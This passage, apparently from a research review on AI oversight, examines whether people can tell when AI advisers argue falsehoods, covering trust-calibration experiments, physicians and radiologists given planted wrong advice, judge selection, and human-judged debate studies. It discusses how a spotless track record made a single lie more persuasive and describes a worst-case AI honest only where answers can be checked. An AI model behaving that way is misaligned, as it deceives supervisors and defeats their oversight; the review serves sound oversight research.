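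In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how often an adviser was right. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly puzzles about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside an accelerating car (the answer is forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, which measured what people had learned, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

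The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison in Experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or none. About half of these students had no conversation and saw only a hint from the AI that named an answer without giving reasons. For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 263 judges on Prolific, who got feedback and talked either to an AI or to another participant.

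The students came from a psychology department's volunteer pool. They presumably received course credit, as did students from the same pool who tested the questions beforehand. The Prolific participants were paid $11 for about 40 minutes. Nobody earned anything for being right. In Experiment 1, the average conversation lasted only 1.2 minutes. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

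The last three columns show the percentage of judges who ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question, according to its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Judges' original confidence | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 21% | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | AI | No | 23% | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 95% | 67 | – | 21 |
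| 3 | AI | No | 95% | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3 | Hint only | Yes | 95% | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3 | Hint only | No | 95% | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 90% | 51 | 45 | – |

With feedback, people were far more likely to follow an AI that had always been right than one that had always been wrong (67% compared with 21% in Experiment 3). Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people, and one that had been right four times persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

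### A good record can make a lie more persuasive

In Experiment 3, everyone had initially answered the fifth question correctly, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Feedback cut the share of people misled from 48% to 21% when their AI had never been right before, but raised it from 38% to 67% when their AI had always been right. Each group had roughly 50 people, and both differences are about three standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Averaged over the two kinds of track record, the AI misled 44% of people with feedback and 43% without it.

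So feedback made the AI's influence depend on its record but didn't make people harder to fool overall. Feedback would protect a judge well against an AI that is often wrong, but it would leave her worse off against one that is always right until it lies once.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it rather than gain it. This fits the first two experiments, in which an AI with no confirmed record already persuaded about 90% of people and so had little room to do better. But the rise from 38% to 67% suggests that a good record builds trust when people already hold a firm belief. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison between the first and last questions showed no significant rise for helpful AIs (83% to 90%). However, the AI's position was true more often on the first question than on the last. An exploratory comparison that largely removed this imbalance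 showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

Feedback also didn't clearly teach people to judge the arguments themselves. Jones and colleagues had expected a bad record to make people think harder, which would give true arguments an advantage over false ones. In Experiment 1, the fifth argument was true for about half the participants. The advantage of true arguments, measured by changes in confidence, was 28 points lower for the AI that had never been right than for the one that had always been right. The groups were small, so the exact figure means little, but the result looks more like general distrust than an ability to tell true arguments from false ones.

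It is also unusually easy for a judge to learn that an adviser is always wrong. On two-option questions, the judge can then pick the other option. A real system would probably be right most of the time, and its occasional errors would be much harder to learn from.

Even judges who noticed that an adviser kept being wrong didn't fully act on it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the AI that had never been right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its final piece of advice. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or somebody had told it to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9). A supervisor who mistakes sabotage for error might respond by explaining the task more clearly, which wouldn't address the sabotage.

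### Hints and human advisers

A conversation persuaded people much more often than a bare hint did (42% compared with 17% across Experiment 3). The effect of the adviser's record was 46 percentage points in conversation with feedback and 19 for hints, but the two effects didn't differ significantly when compared as odds, which was the comparison Jones and colleagues had planned. People may just have learned that the AI's recommendation was a good or bad sign, as they would with a coloured light, rather than forming a relationship with it.

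That account fits the human advisers less well. Their record had no significant effect (51% for those who had always been right, 45% for those who had been right half the time), even though it was just as informative as the AI's. The humans often gave bad reasons for right answers. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Jones and colleagues suggest that explanations like this kept the human advisers from getting credit for being right. An AI that always explains itself fluently would still get that credit.

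### How the choice of questions shaped the results

Jones and colleagues chose each person's five questions according to that person's confidence. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Someone who is only 21% confident might change her answer whatever the adviser argues. Jones and colleagues put the probability of this at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is her confidence, or about 40% here. In Experiment 1, 61% of people followed the consistently wrong AI, about 21 points more than chance. In Experiment 3, 48% followed it, but they started out 95% confident, so chance accounts for only about 3 points and the effect is larger.

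Neither figure describes an ordinary question, on which people's confidence averaged about 65%. The 48% also isn't comparable with the 15-point harm from Claude in the paid quiz. Unaided accuracy on the fifth question of Experiment 3 was 100%, because Jones and colleagues picked a question that each person had got right. Some of those answers were probably lucky, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Some people would have got the question wrong if they had answered it again without an adviser, so 48 points is an upper limit on the harm.

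The choice of questions matters even more for the finding that people learn nothing without feedback. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) had found that people can tell good advisers from bad without being told who was right. Its 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, then heard a recorded opinion from one of four advisers. Half of the volunteers were never told the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that these people used their own confidence in place of feedback, since an adviser who contradicts you when you are sure of your answer is probably wrong.

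Even simple agreement carries some information. If a judge is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-option question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The volunteers were right about 71% of the time. An adviser who is always right would agree with such a judge 71% of the time, and one who is never right would agree with her 29% of the time, a difference she could notice. But if the judge is right only half the time, both advisers would agree with her 50% of the time, so she couldn't tell them apart by how often they agree with her.

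Jones and colleagues put their participants in that position. The first four questions were ones the person had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. The AI agreed with two of those answers and disputed the other two, regardless of how accurate it was. Participants got no feedback, so the AI's arguments were their only clue to its reliability. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prevented learning. A judge who usually knows her subject would have more evidence of an adviser's reliability, as people in the paid quiz did when Claude disputed answers they were sure of.

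People most want to supervise AI on questions where judges are close to guessing, and on those questions an adviser's agreement with the judge is almost no evidence that the adviser is reliable. A judge who relies on agreement and holds a common misconception will favour whichever adviser shares it. When Pescetelli and Yeung gave people advisers whose errors matched their own, those who received no feedback put the most trust in the adviser who shared their biases.

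### Truth helped only against confident judges

Even without feedback, people might resist a dishonest adviser if its false arguments were less convincing. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each conversation, the AI disagreed with the judge, and its record gave no clue to whether it was telling the truth. The AI won 81% of the conversations in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood.

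The advantage of true arguments over false ones grew with the judge's initial confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Most of the change came from judges who had initially been right. False arguments persuaded an estimated 82% of them at 50% confidence and 60% at 90%. The truth had no such advantage when judges received only a bare hint, so something in the conversation must have exposed the falsehoods. These analyses were exploratory.

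Part of the explanation may be that the AI sometimes conceded. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had dropped the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had also conceded on some of the questions they kept. Judges may therefore not be able to rely on newer models conceding.

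People who resisted false arguments didn't learn to distrust the adviser that made them. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true arguments that contradicted them and 48% of the false ones. Yet on the fifth question, the adviser that had been wrong throughout was as persuasive as the one that had been right. Perhaps people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, since their confident answers were wrong nearly half the time.

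### Would practice on known answers carry over?

Nobody can give judges feedback on the hardest questions, because nobody knows the answers. Judges could instead practise on questions with known answers, in the hope that what they learn carries over to the hardest ones. Michael and colleagues propose a similar approach for debate. They would give skilled judges calibration training and continuous feedback on hard questions, including ones that exploit people's biases, and use the judges' decisions to train an AI judge.

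Jones and colleagues' feedback groups show that people can carry over some of what they learn about an AI to a new question, because they answered the fifth question before finding out whether the AI was right about it. But that question was another puzzle of the same kind, and it came minutes later.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested carry-over between subjects. They had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten rounds of each and feedback after every round. People who finished one task thinking the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Their opinions also changed slowly, at about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies. In the version of the rule that Biswas and colleagues used, somebody who starts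 with an estimate *p* that is worth *S* earlier observations should, after *c* successes and *f* failures, believe that the AI is right with probability

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

A judge might expect an AI to be right 80% of the time and hold that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. If its next four answers are wrong, she should lower her estimate to 57%. If she lowers it by only half as much as she should, she still expects about 69% accuracy and keeps following the AI.

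The average hides an uneven pattern, however. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, went back to the same data and found that 67% of the ratings didn't change at all after feedback. When people did change their rating, they moved it by nearly as much as Bayes' rule implies. (An unchanged rating may hide a small change of mind, since people tend to give round numbers.)

People in that experiment carried over a general opinion of the AI, which can mislead them when the AI is good at one subject and bad at another. People seem to find such differences hard to predict. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports that people who saw one answer and guessed whether the next would be right were more accurate about humans than about the language models of the time. The worst case for a supervisor would be an AI that is honest wherever somebody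 can check and dishonest elsewhere. During practice with feedback, it would build up the spotless record that made people easier to fool in Experiment 3.

Learning to spot bad arguments would be more useful than forming an opinion of one AI, but there is little evidence on whether feedback teaches this skill. The closest result is about beliefs rather than skill. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read a debate on one aspect of an unfamiliar technology, then asked them a related question about another aspect. Accuracy on the related question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the rise was far from statistically significant.

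Researchers could test whether feedback teaches judges a general skill at spotting false arguments. They could have two groups practise on physics questions, give feedback to only one, and then show both groups true and false arguments about chemistry from an unfamiliar AI without revealing the correct answers. If feedback builds the skill, the group that received it should reject more of the false arguments without rejecting more of the true ones. This test wouldn't rule out an AI that behaves well only when somebody can check. Supervisors could make that strategy riskier by mixing in questions with known answers, as long as the AI couldn't identify them.

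## Does expertise protect a judge?

People use "expertise" to mean several things, and a person can have one without the others. A chemist knows a lot about chemical reactions. A courtroom judge probably doesn't, but has spent years weighing other people's arguments. Some people have neither background but enjoy thinking hard and do it without being asked. Given a false argument about a reaction, the chemist may recognise that the claim is false, the courtroom judge may notice that it doesn't follow from the evidence, and the person who enjoys thinking will at least look for a problem.

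Much of the evidence on subject knowledge comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given professionals wrong advice.

### Physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

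These physicians had much of what online participants lack. They knew the subject, had more than twelve minutes a case, could look things up and had studied how to catch a chatbot's mistakes. Those who got recommendations with planted errors still scored lower for diagnostic reasoning, at 73.3% compared with 84.9% for those who got the original recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who got the planted errors also put the right diagnosis at the top of their list less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

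The averages probably understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because the second group also received three sound ones. If sound advice helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, where it would be about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

That loss still isn't the harm from false advice as defined earlier, because nobody in the trial worked without AI. The trial compared false advice with good advice, so some of the loss is help that the second group didn't get. Suppose physicians would have scored 75% on these cases without AI. They scored roughly 62% on the cases with planted errors, so 13 points of the loss would be harm and the other 10 would be missing help. All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't make them safe from false advice.

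*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study that did include a baseline. Correct AI recommendations helped the 223 healthcare professionals a great deal, but wrong ones made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. So wrong advice can harm professionals' judgments even in their own field. A study would need to give experts and novices the same cases to show whether wrong advice harms experts less.

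### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Dratsch and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

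The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Experience | With a correct suggestion (*T*) | With a wrong suggestion (*F*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often, while moderate experience made little difference. The very experienced group also kept the full benefit of correct suggestions, as we would expect if they were telling right suggestions from wrong ones rather than distrusting suggestions in general.

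But the pattern may only reflect how well each group reads mammograms, just as better problem-solving could explain why some people in Shaw and Nave's third study rejected more wrong advice. This study had no unaided condition either. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 75% alone and the inexperienced ones 50%, then wrong suggestions lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Expertise would then have raised accuracy with or without wrong suggestions, but not reduced the harm they did.

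A hospital might not care about this distinction, since it wants correct ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings, but they were still wrong more often than right. The study had only 27 people in three groups, so the exact figures could easily be far off. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists easier to mislead, as a perfect record did for people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

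The radiologists saw only ratings, with no arguments to support them, but work with language models suggests the same pattern. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared, and longer reasoning by the model didn't restore it. So the physicians who gained most from the advice also depended on its being right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

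All of this suggests that subject knowledge protects judges mainly by letting them work out the answer, or much of it, themselves. A company that wants to check an AI's chemistry should therefore hire chemists, but the protection should shrink as the questions get harder. On a question that no chemist can answer, a professor may be in much the same position as the inexperienced radiologists, with little basis for judging an AI's confident suggestion.

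### Courtroom judges and the bat-and-ball problem

Skill at judging arguments may still protect people who don't know enough about the subject. Courtroom judges are the obvious people to test, because they hear opposing arguments for a living, usually about matters in which they have no training.

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges the original three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shaw and Nave later adapted. According to the ABA Journal, a lawyers' magazine, 15% of the judges got all three right and 31% got none. They did worse than Harvard students and better than University of Michigan students. The judges therefore solved between a third and a half of the problems, while Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants solved 46% of theirs without AI. The two versions of the test differ, but these results don't suggest that experience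 as a judge had made them unusually resistant to tempting wrong answers.

Judges also made mistakes on legal problems. ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making* reports that they seemed to rely on intuition when they awarded damages, weighed statistical evidence of liability and predicted the outcome of appeals. Vivid facts influenced them. Absurd settlement demands and unrelated numerical caps did too, much as the digits of a phone number influenced the students in Nairobi.

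These results call for some caution because the written problems left out most of what happens in court, including the other side's argument. In a real case the opposing lawyer would tell the judge that the settlement demand was absurd, and a practised judge might be very good at using that objection. The studies also compared judges with students only on the reflection test, so we can't tell whether untrained people would have done worse on the legal problems. Guthrie and colleagues propose some remedies that they did not test. They suggest giving judges more time and encouraging them to write opinions that explain their decisions, and they think training, peer review and checklists could also help.

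### Choosing and training judges for debate

Irving and Askell (2019) discuss the same problem for debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They accept that an untrained person picked at random might fall for a convincing fallacy, but suggest that developers could look for good judges instead. Developers could compare each person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts or of people who had longer to think. If that failed, they could use questions with known answers. Practice, exercises against common biases, and methods such as drawing out the structure of an argument might then improve the chosen judges further.

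Irving and Askell say that the scheme depends on skill at judging carrying over from one subject to another. If a person who judges debates about history well is no better than anyone else at judging debates about biology, there is little reason to trust her on the new questions that a very capable AI would raise. They present all this as open questions for social scientists, and argue that researchers should start answering them before AI systems can debate well.

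Selecting skilled judges is also hard. A test made of questions the candidates can answer alone would identify people who know the answers, as the radiology results suggest. To test skill at judging, developers would need many questions that candidates can't answer until they hear the debate. If one judge is right in 60% of debates and another in 70%, the weaker judge has more than a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one over 25 debates each. Over 100 debates, the chance is about 8%. If a debate takes half an hour, testing each candidate on 100 debates would take 50 hours.

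Researchers have since run debates with selected judges, but the questions and debaters also differed between experiments, so it is hard to attribute the results to the choice of judge. Forecasting is a better precedent. In tournaments on world events, Philip Tetlock and his collaborators identified a small group of people who kept predicting much better than the rest, and called them superforecasters. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that a training module lasting less than an hour improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. Practice and cognitive ability helped too. So organisers can find people with good judgment and can also teach it, at least when the outcomes are known within a year or so and the predictions can be scored.

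### Experts and superforecasters try to persuade each other

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest thing to a test of how skilled judges respond to determined persuaders, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Participants forecast how likely each danger was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They worked first alone, then with others from their own group, and then in mixed teams where superforecasters and experts argued.

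The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. They could not do this for distant questions, such as extinction by 2100, so there they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. They also gave participants incentives to share good arguments. Everyone therefore had reasons to explain themselves well and to understand the other side, and about four months to do so.

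Hardly anyone changed their forecast. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

This result can't be compared directly with the 13-point shift in policy views among Prolific participants after about 14 minutes with an AI, so the comparison doesn't show that skilled people with months to think are nearly immune to persuasion. Even if the superforecasters had fully adopted the experts' figure, they would have moved by only 2.6 points out of 100. Their persuaders were also human, and were arguing for their own beliefs rather than assigned positions.

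The larger problem is that nobody knows the right answer. A superforecaster who stuck to 0.38% may have correctly given weak arguments little weight, but she may just as easily have ignored strong ones, so small movement alone doesn't show good judgment or bad. The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, so whatever probability the evidence supported, at least one group was off by a factor of nearly three. At least one group should therefore have moved further, but the tournament results don't show which.

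Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because people who updated carefully on evidence should have converged more than these did. Looking for confirmation is easier to get away with when embarrassing feedback is decades away.

When the institute scored the short-range questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given roughly a 2% chance of that happening by 2025, and the experts about 9%. Some of the superforecasters' resistance on AI therefore looks like a mistake in hindsight. But people's accuracy on the short-range questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the scores don't settle the dispute about extinction.

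Unlike these participants, who were defending positions they had already taken, a debate judge can have the advantage of coming to the question without a side.

### People who like to think

Disposition is easier to measure than skill. Psychologists call the tendency to engage in and enjoy hard thinking "need for cognition" and measure it with a short questionnaire. Shaw and Nave gave their participants such a questionnaire, three questions about trust in AI, and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

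Each figure in the table shows how the odds change for a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the trait. A figure above 1 means more reliance on the AI. The last column covers all of Shaw and Nave's experiments and concerns how strongly a person's accuracy depended on whether the AI was right.

| Trait | Followed wrong advice after asking for it, Study 1 | Followed any advice after asking for it, Study 2 | Accuracy depended on the AI, all studies |
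|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 2.51 | 2.81 |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) | 0.83 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.69 |

Trust in AI is the only trait with a consistent relationship to reliance. In Study 1, people with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to accept wrong advice, presumably because they could solve more of the problems themselves. The Study 2 figure doesn't contradict this, because it combines right and wrong advice, so a person who accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice could have an average score.

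Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, seems to have protected people mostly because those who scored higher on it used the assistant less. In Study 1, they got more problems right when the AI was set to be wrong, but they also opened the chat less often. Once they had asked the AI, they weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. A debate judge can't protect herself this way because she has to listen to the AIs.

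Even where the relationships are clearer, people still rely heavily on the assistant. Across all the experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. For someone two standard deviations above average in fluid intelligence (roughly the top 2% of people), the pooled figure implies that the odds would still be about eight times higher.

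Jones and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction. In their first three experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire designed to measure how easily other people persuade them. Of its ten parts, need for cognition was the main one associated with the results. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up with the adviser's answer. By comparison, when participants received feedback, an AI's good or bad record changed that likelihood by 46 points.

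Jones and colleagues adjust for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth, but the 3.9 points measure resistance to true and false arguments together. They therefore don't show that people who enjoy thinking resist false arguments more than true ones. People with low trust in AI may also resist both kinds of argument, because they are generally distrustful.

These are correlations, and they are harder to interpret because both teams gave out their questionnaires after the main task. Someone who has just accepted an AI's answers to half a dozen problems may report trusting AI *because* she has been relying on it, and someone whom an adviser has just talked out of several answers may be less inclined to say she enjoys thinking. Shaw and Nave's Study 2 offers limited evidence against the idea that only less able people rely on AI. Participants who opened the chat at least twice trusted AI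 more than the others did and enjoyed thinking a little less, but they scored just as well on the intelligence test.

The direction of causation wouldn't matter much for choosing judges, as long as need for cognition predicted who would resist a false argument. But the effect is small. If developers hired only the top sixth of candidates on this trait, those judges would average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. Based on the figure from Jones and colleagues, an adviser would persuade them about six percentage points less often than it persuades people in general, and some of the arguments they rejected would be true.

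## Why did early debate experiments with human judges disagree?

Between 2022 and 2024, three teams tested whether debate helps people answer hard reading questions and reached different conclusions. All three took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The judges either had too little time to read the whole story or never saw it. The first team found that reading arguments for both answers didn't make judges more accurate, while the other two found that judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

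It is tempting to put this down to the judges. The first team began with workers from Mechanical Turk, while the later teams used university debaters and people with weeks of practice. But nearly everything else differed too, including what each team compared debate with. (The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The best AI debater in any of them was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.)

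### Written arguments and a time limit

The earliest experiment was by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 freelance writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers to a question, in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations as evidence. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds to pick an answer. The workers alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both sides' quotations and arguments.

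The judges earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents if they were right, so most of their pay depended on accuracy. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed to help because of problems in the arguments themselves. The writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, those who said they read the arguments were no more accurate when shown them than those who said they ignored them. Varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds in pilots also made almost no difference, although even 120 seconds may have been too short.

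Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. For one question, the right answer was that an alien ship mainly wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. The first writer for the wrong answer claimed that the story hinted at bounty hunters, and the writer of the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions any.

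This time the researchers chose their judges more carefully. They received 144 applications through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and hired 32 people, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers. After a pilot they kept the 16 who were most accurate after up to five minutes with the story. They may therefore have selected people who were good at finding answers in a text, which is a different skill from weighing arguments.

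In the main experiment, judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they answered other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments. In the pilot, the better judges had typically spent about a minute on each set of arguments and two minutes with the story. Five minutes was more than those judges usually took, but far too little to read the whole 5,000-word story.

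Judges could also abstain. At first, a judge who answered with full confidence gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Answering was therefore worthwhile only when a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. So the researchers changed the amounts to a gain of 45 cents, a loss of 55 cents and 20 cents for abstaining, which raised the threshold to about 75%.

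The table shows the percentages for judges' second answers. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Saw arguments and rebuttals | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81 |
| Lower | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 78 |
| Higher | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83 |
| Higher | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 83 |

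The arguments didn't help under either scheme. They may have done slight harm under the first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reported test statistics imply that only 13 judges were in the comparison, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may be more harmful when stakes are low and have no effect when they are high, but their experiment is poor evidence for this. The second payment scheme narrowed the gap between the best and worst result for one answer from $1.20 to $1.00, so it didn't raise the stakes. It did raise the reward for admitting doubt. Judges also worked under the second scheme later, when they had more practice and had read a note saying that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task.

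The researchers concluded that debate might not suit reading comprehension, though it could still help with highly technical questions. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, and the researchers suspected that these made the task especially hard. Two other teams then got better results with questions from the same collection.

### Live debates with a price on every extra turn

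Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 debates and consultancies, about 22 per person. Judges learned the right answer after each one, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

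The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. In each round, each debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had checked against the text. The judge then reported how likely they thought each answer was, asked questions or demanded evidence, and decided whether to continue. In one debate, a judge kept asking for a whole passage of dialogue until it became clear that one debater's evidence came from before the plot twist, earlier in the story than the other's.

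Since their hourly wage didn't depend on their answers, the judges' incentive was their place on the leaderboard, which went by average score. The score came from a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a judge according to the probability she gave to the correct answer:

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is her final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Scores are never above zero. A judge who stops at once scores −1 if she says 50%. If she says 90%, she scores −0.15 when she is right and −3.32 when she is wrong. She gets the best average score by reporting her true belief, because overstating her confidence lowers her score much more when she is wrong than it raises it when she is right.

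The second term puts a price on each extra turn. Michael and colleagues illustrate it with a judge who is 90% sure. If her confidence is accurate, her expected score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47.

At 92% it would be −0.40. A turn that took her from 90% to 92% would be worth taking, because she would gain 0.07 and lose 0.05. A turn that took her only to 91% wouldn't be worth taking, because she would gain only 0.03.

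The judge can't know in advance that a turn will make her surer, because if she did, she should already be surer. Suppose instead that she has an eight-in-nine chance of ending up 95% sure and a one-in-nine chance of dropping to 50%, for an average of 90%. Her expected score before the penalty rises from −0.47 to −0.37, a gain of about twice the penalty for the turn. But if the turn could only move her to 92% or 80%, with the average still 90%, the gain would be about 0.01, which is less than the penalty, and she should stop. Under this rule, a judge does better by continuing when she might hear something that would change her mind.

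Judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with a human. The difference was statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to about 20 points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which the judge was wrong, about 25 of each kind, and recorded what went wrong, often finding several problems in one session. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't make good use of the evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to the judge's mistaken intuition. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before either debater could respond to her latest reasoning.

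These last mistakes are surprising because the judges were competing on a leaderboard and were paid hourly for any extra time. Michael and colleagues had set the penalty low enough to make continuing worthwhile until a judge was very confident. They suspect that the effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, which they hadn't allowed for. They propose either a bigger incentive for being right or a rule that judges must wait another round.

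### The same judges with AI debaters

When the team replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage. Judges from the same pool were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated it worse at answering its opponent. Motivated, practised judges evidently weren't enough to make debate better than consultancy.

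Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved the AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. Consultants got 300 words per argument, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

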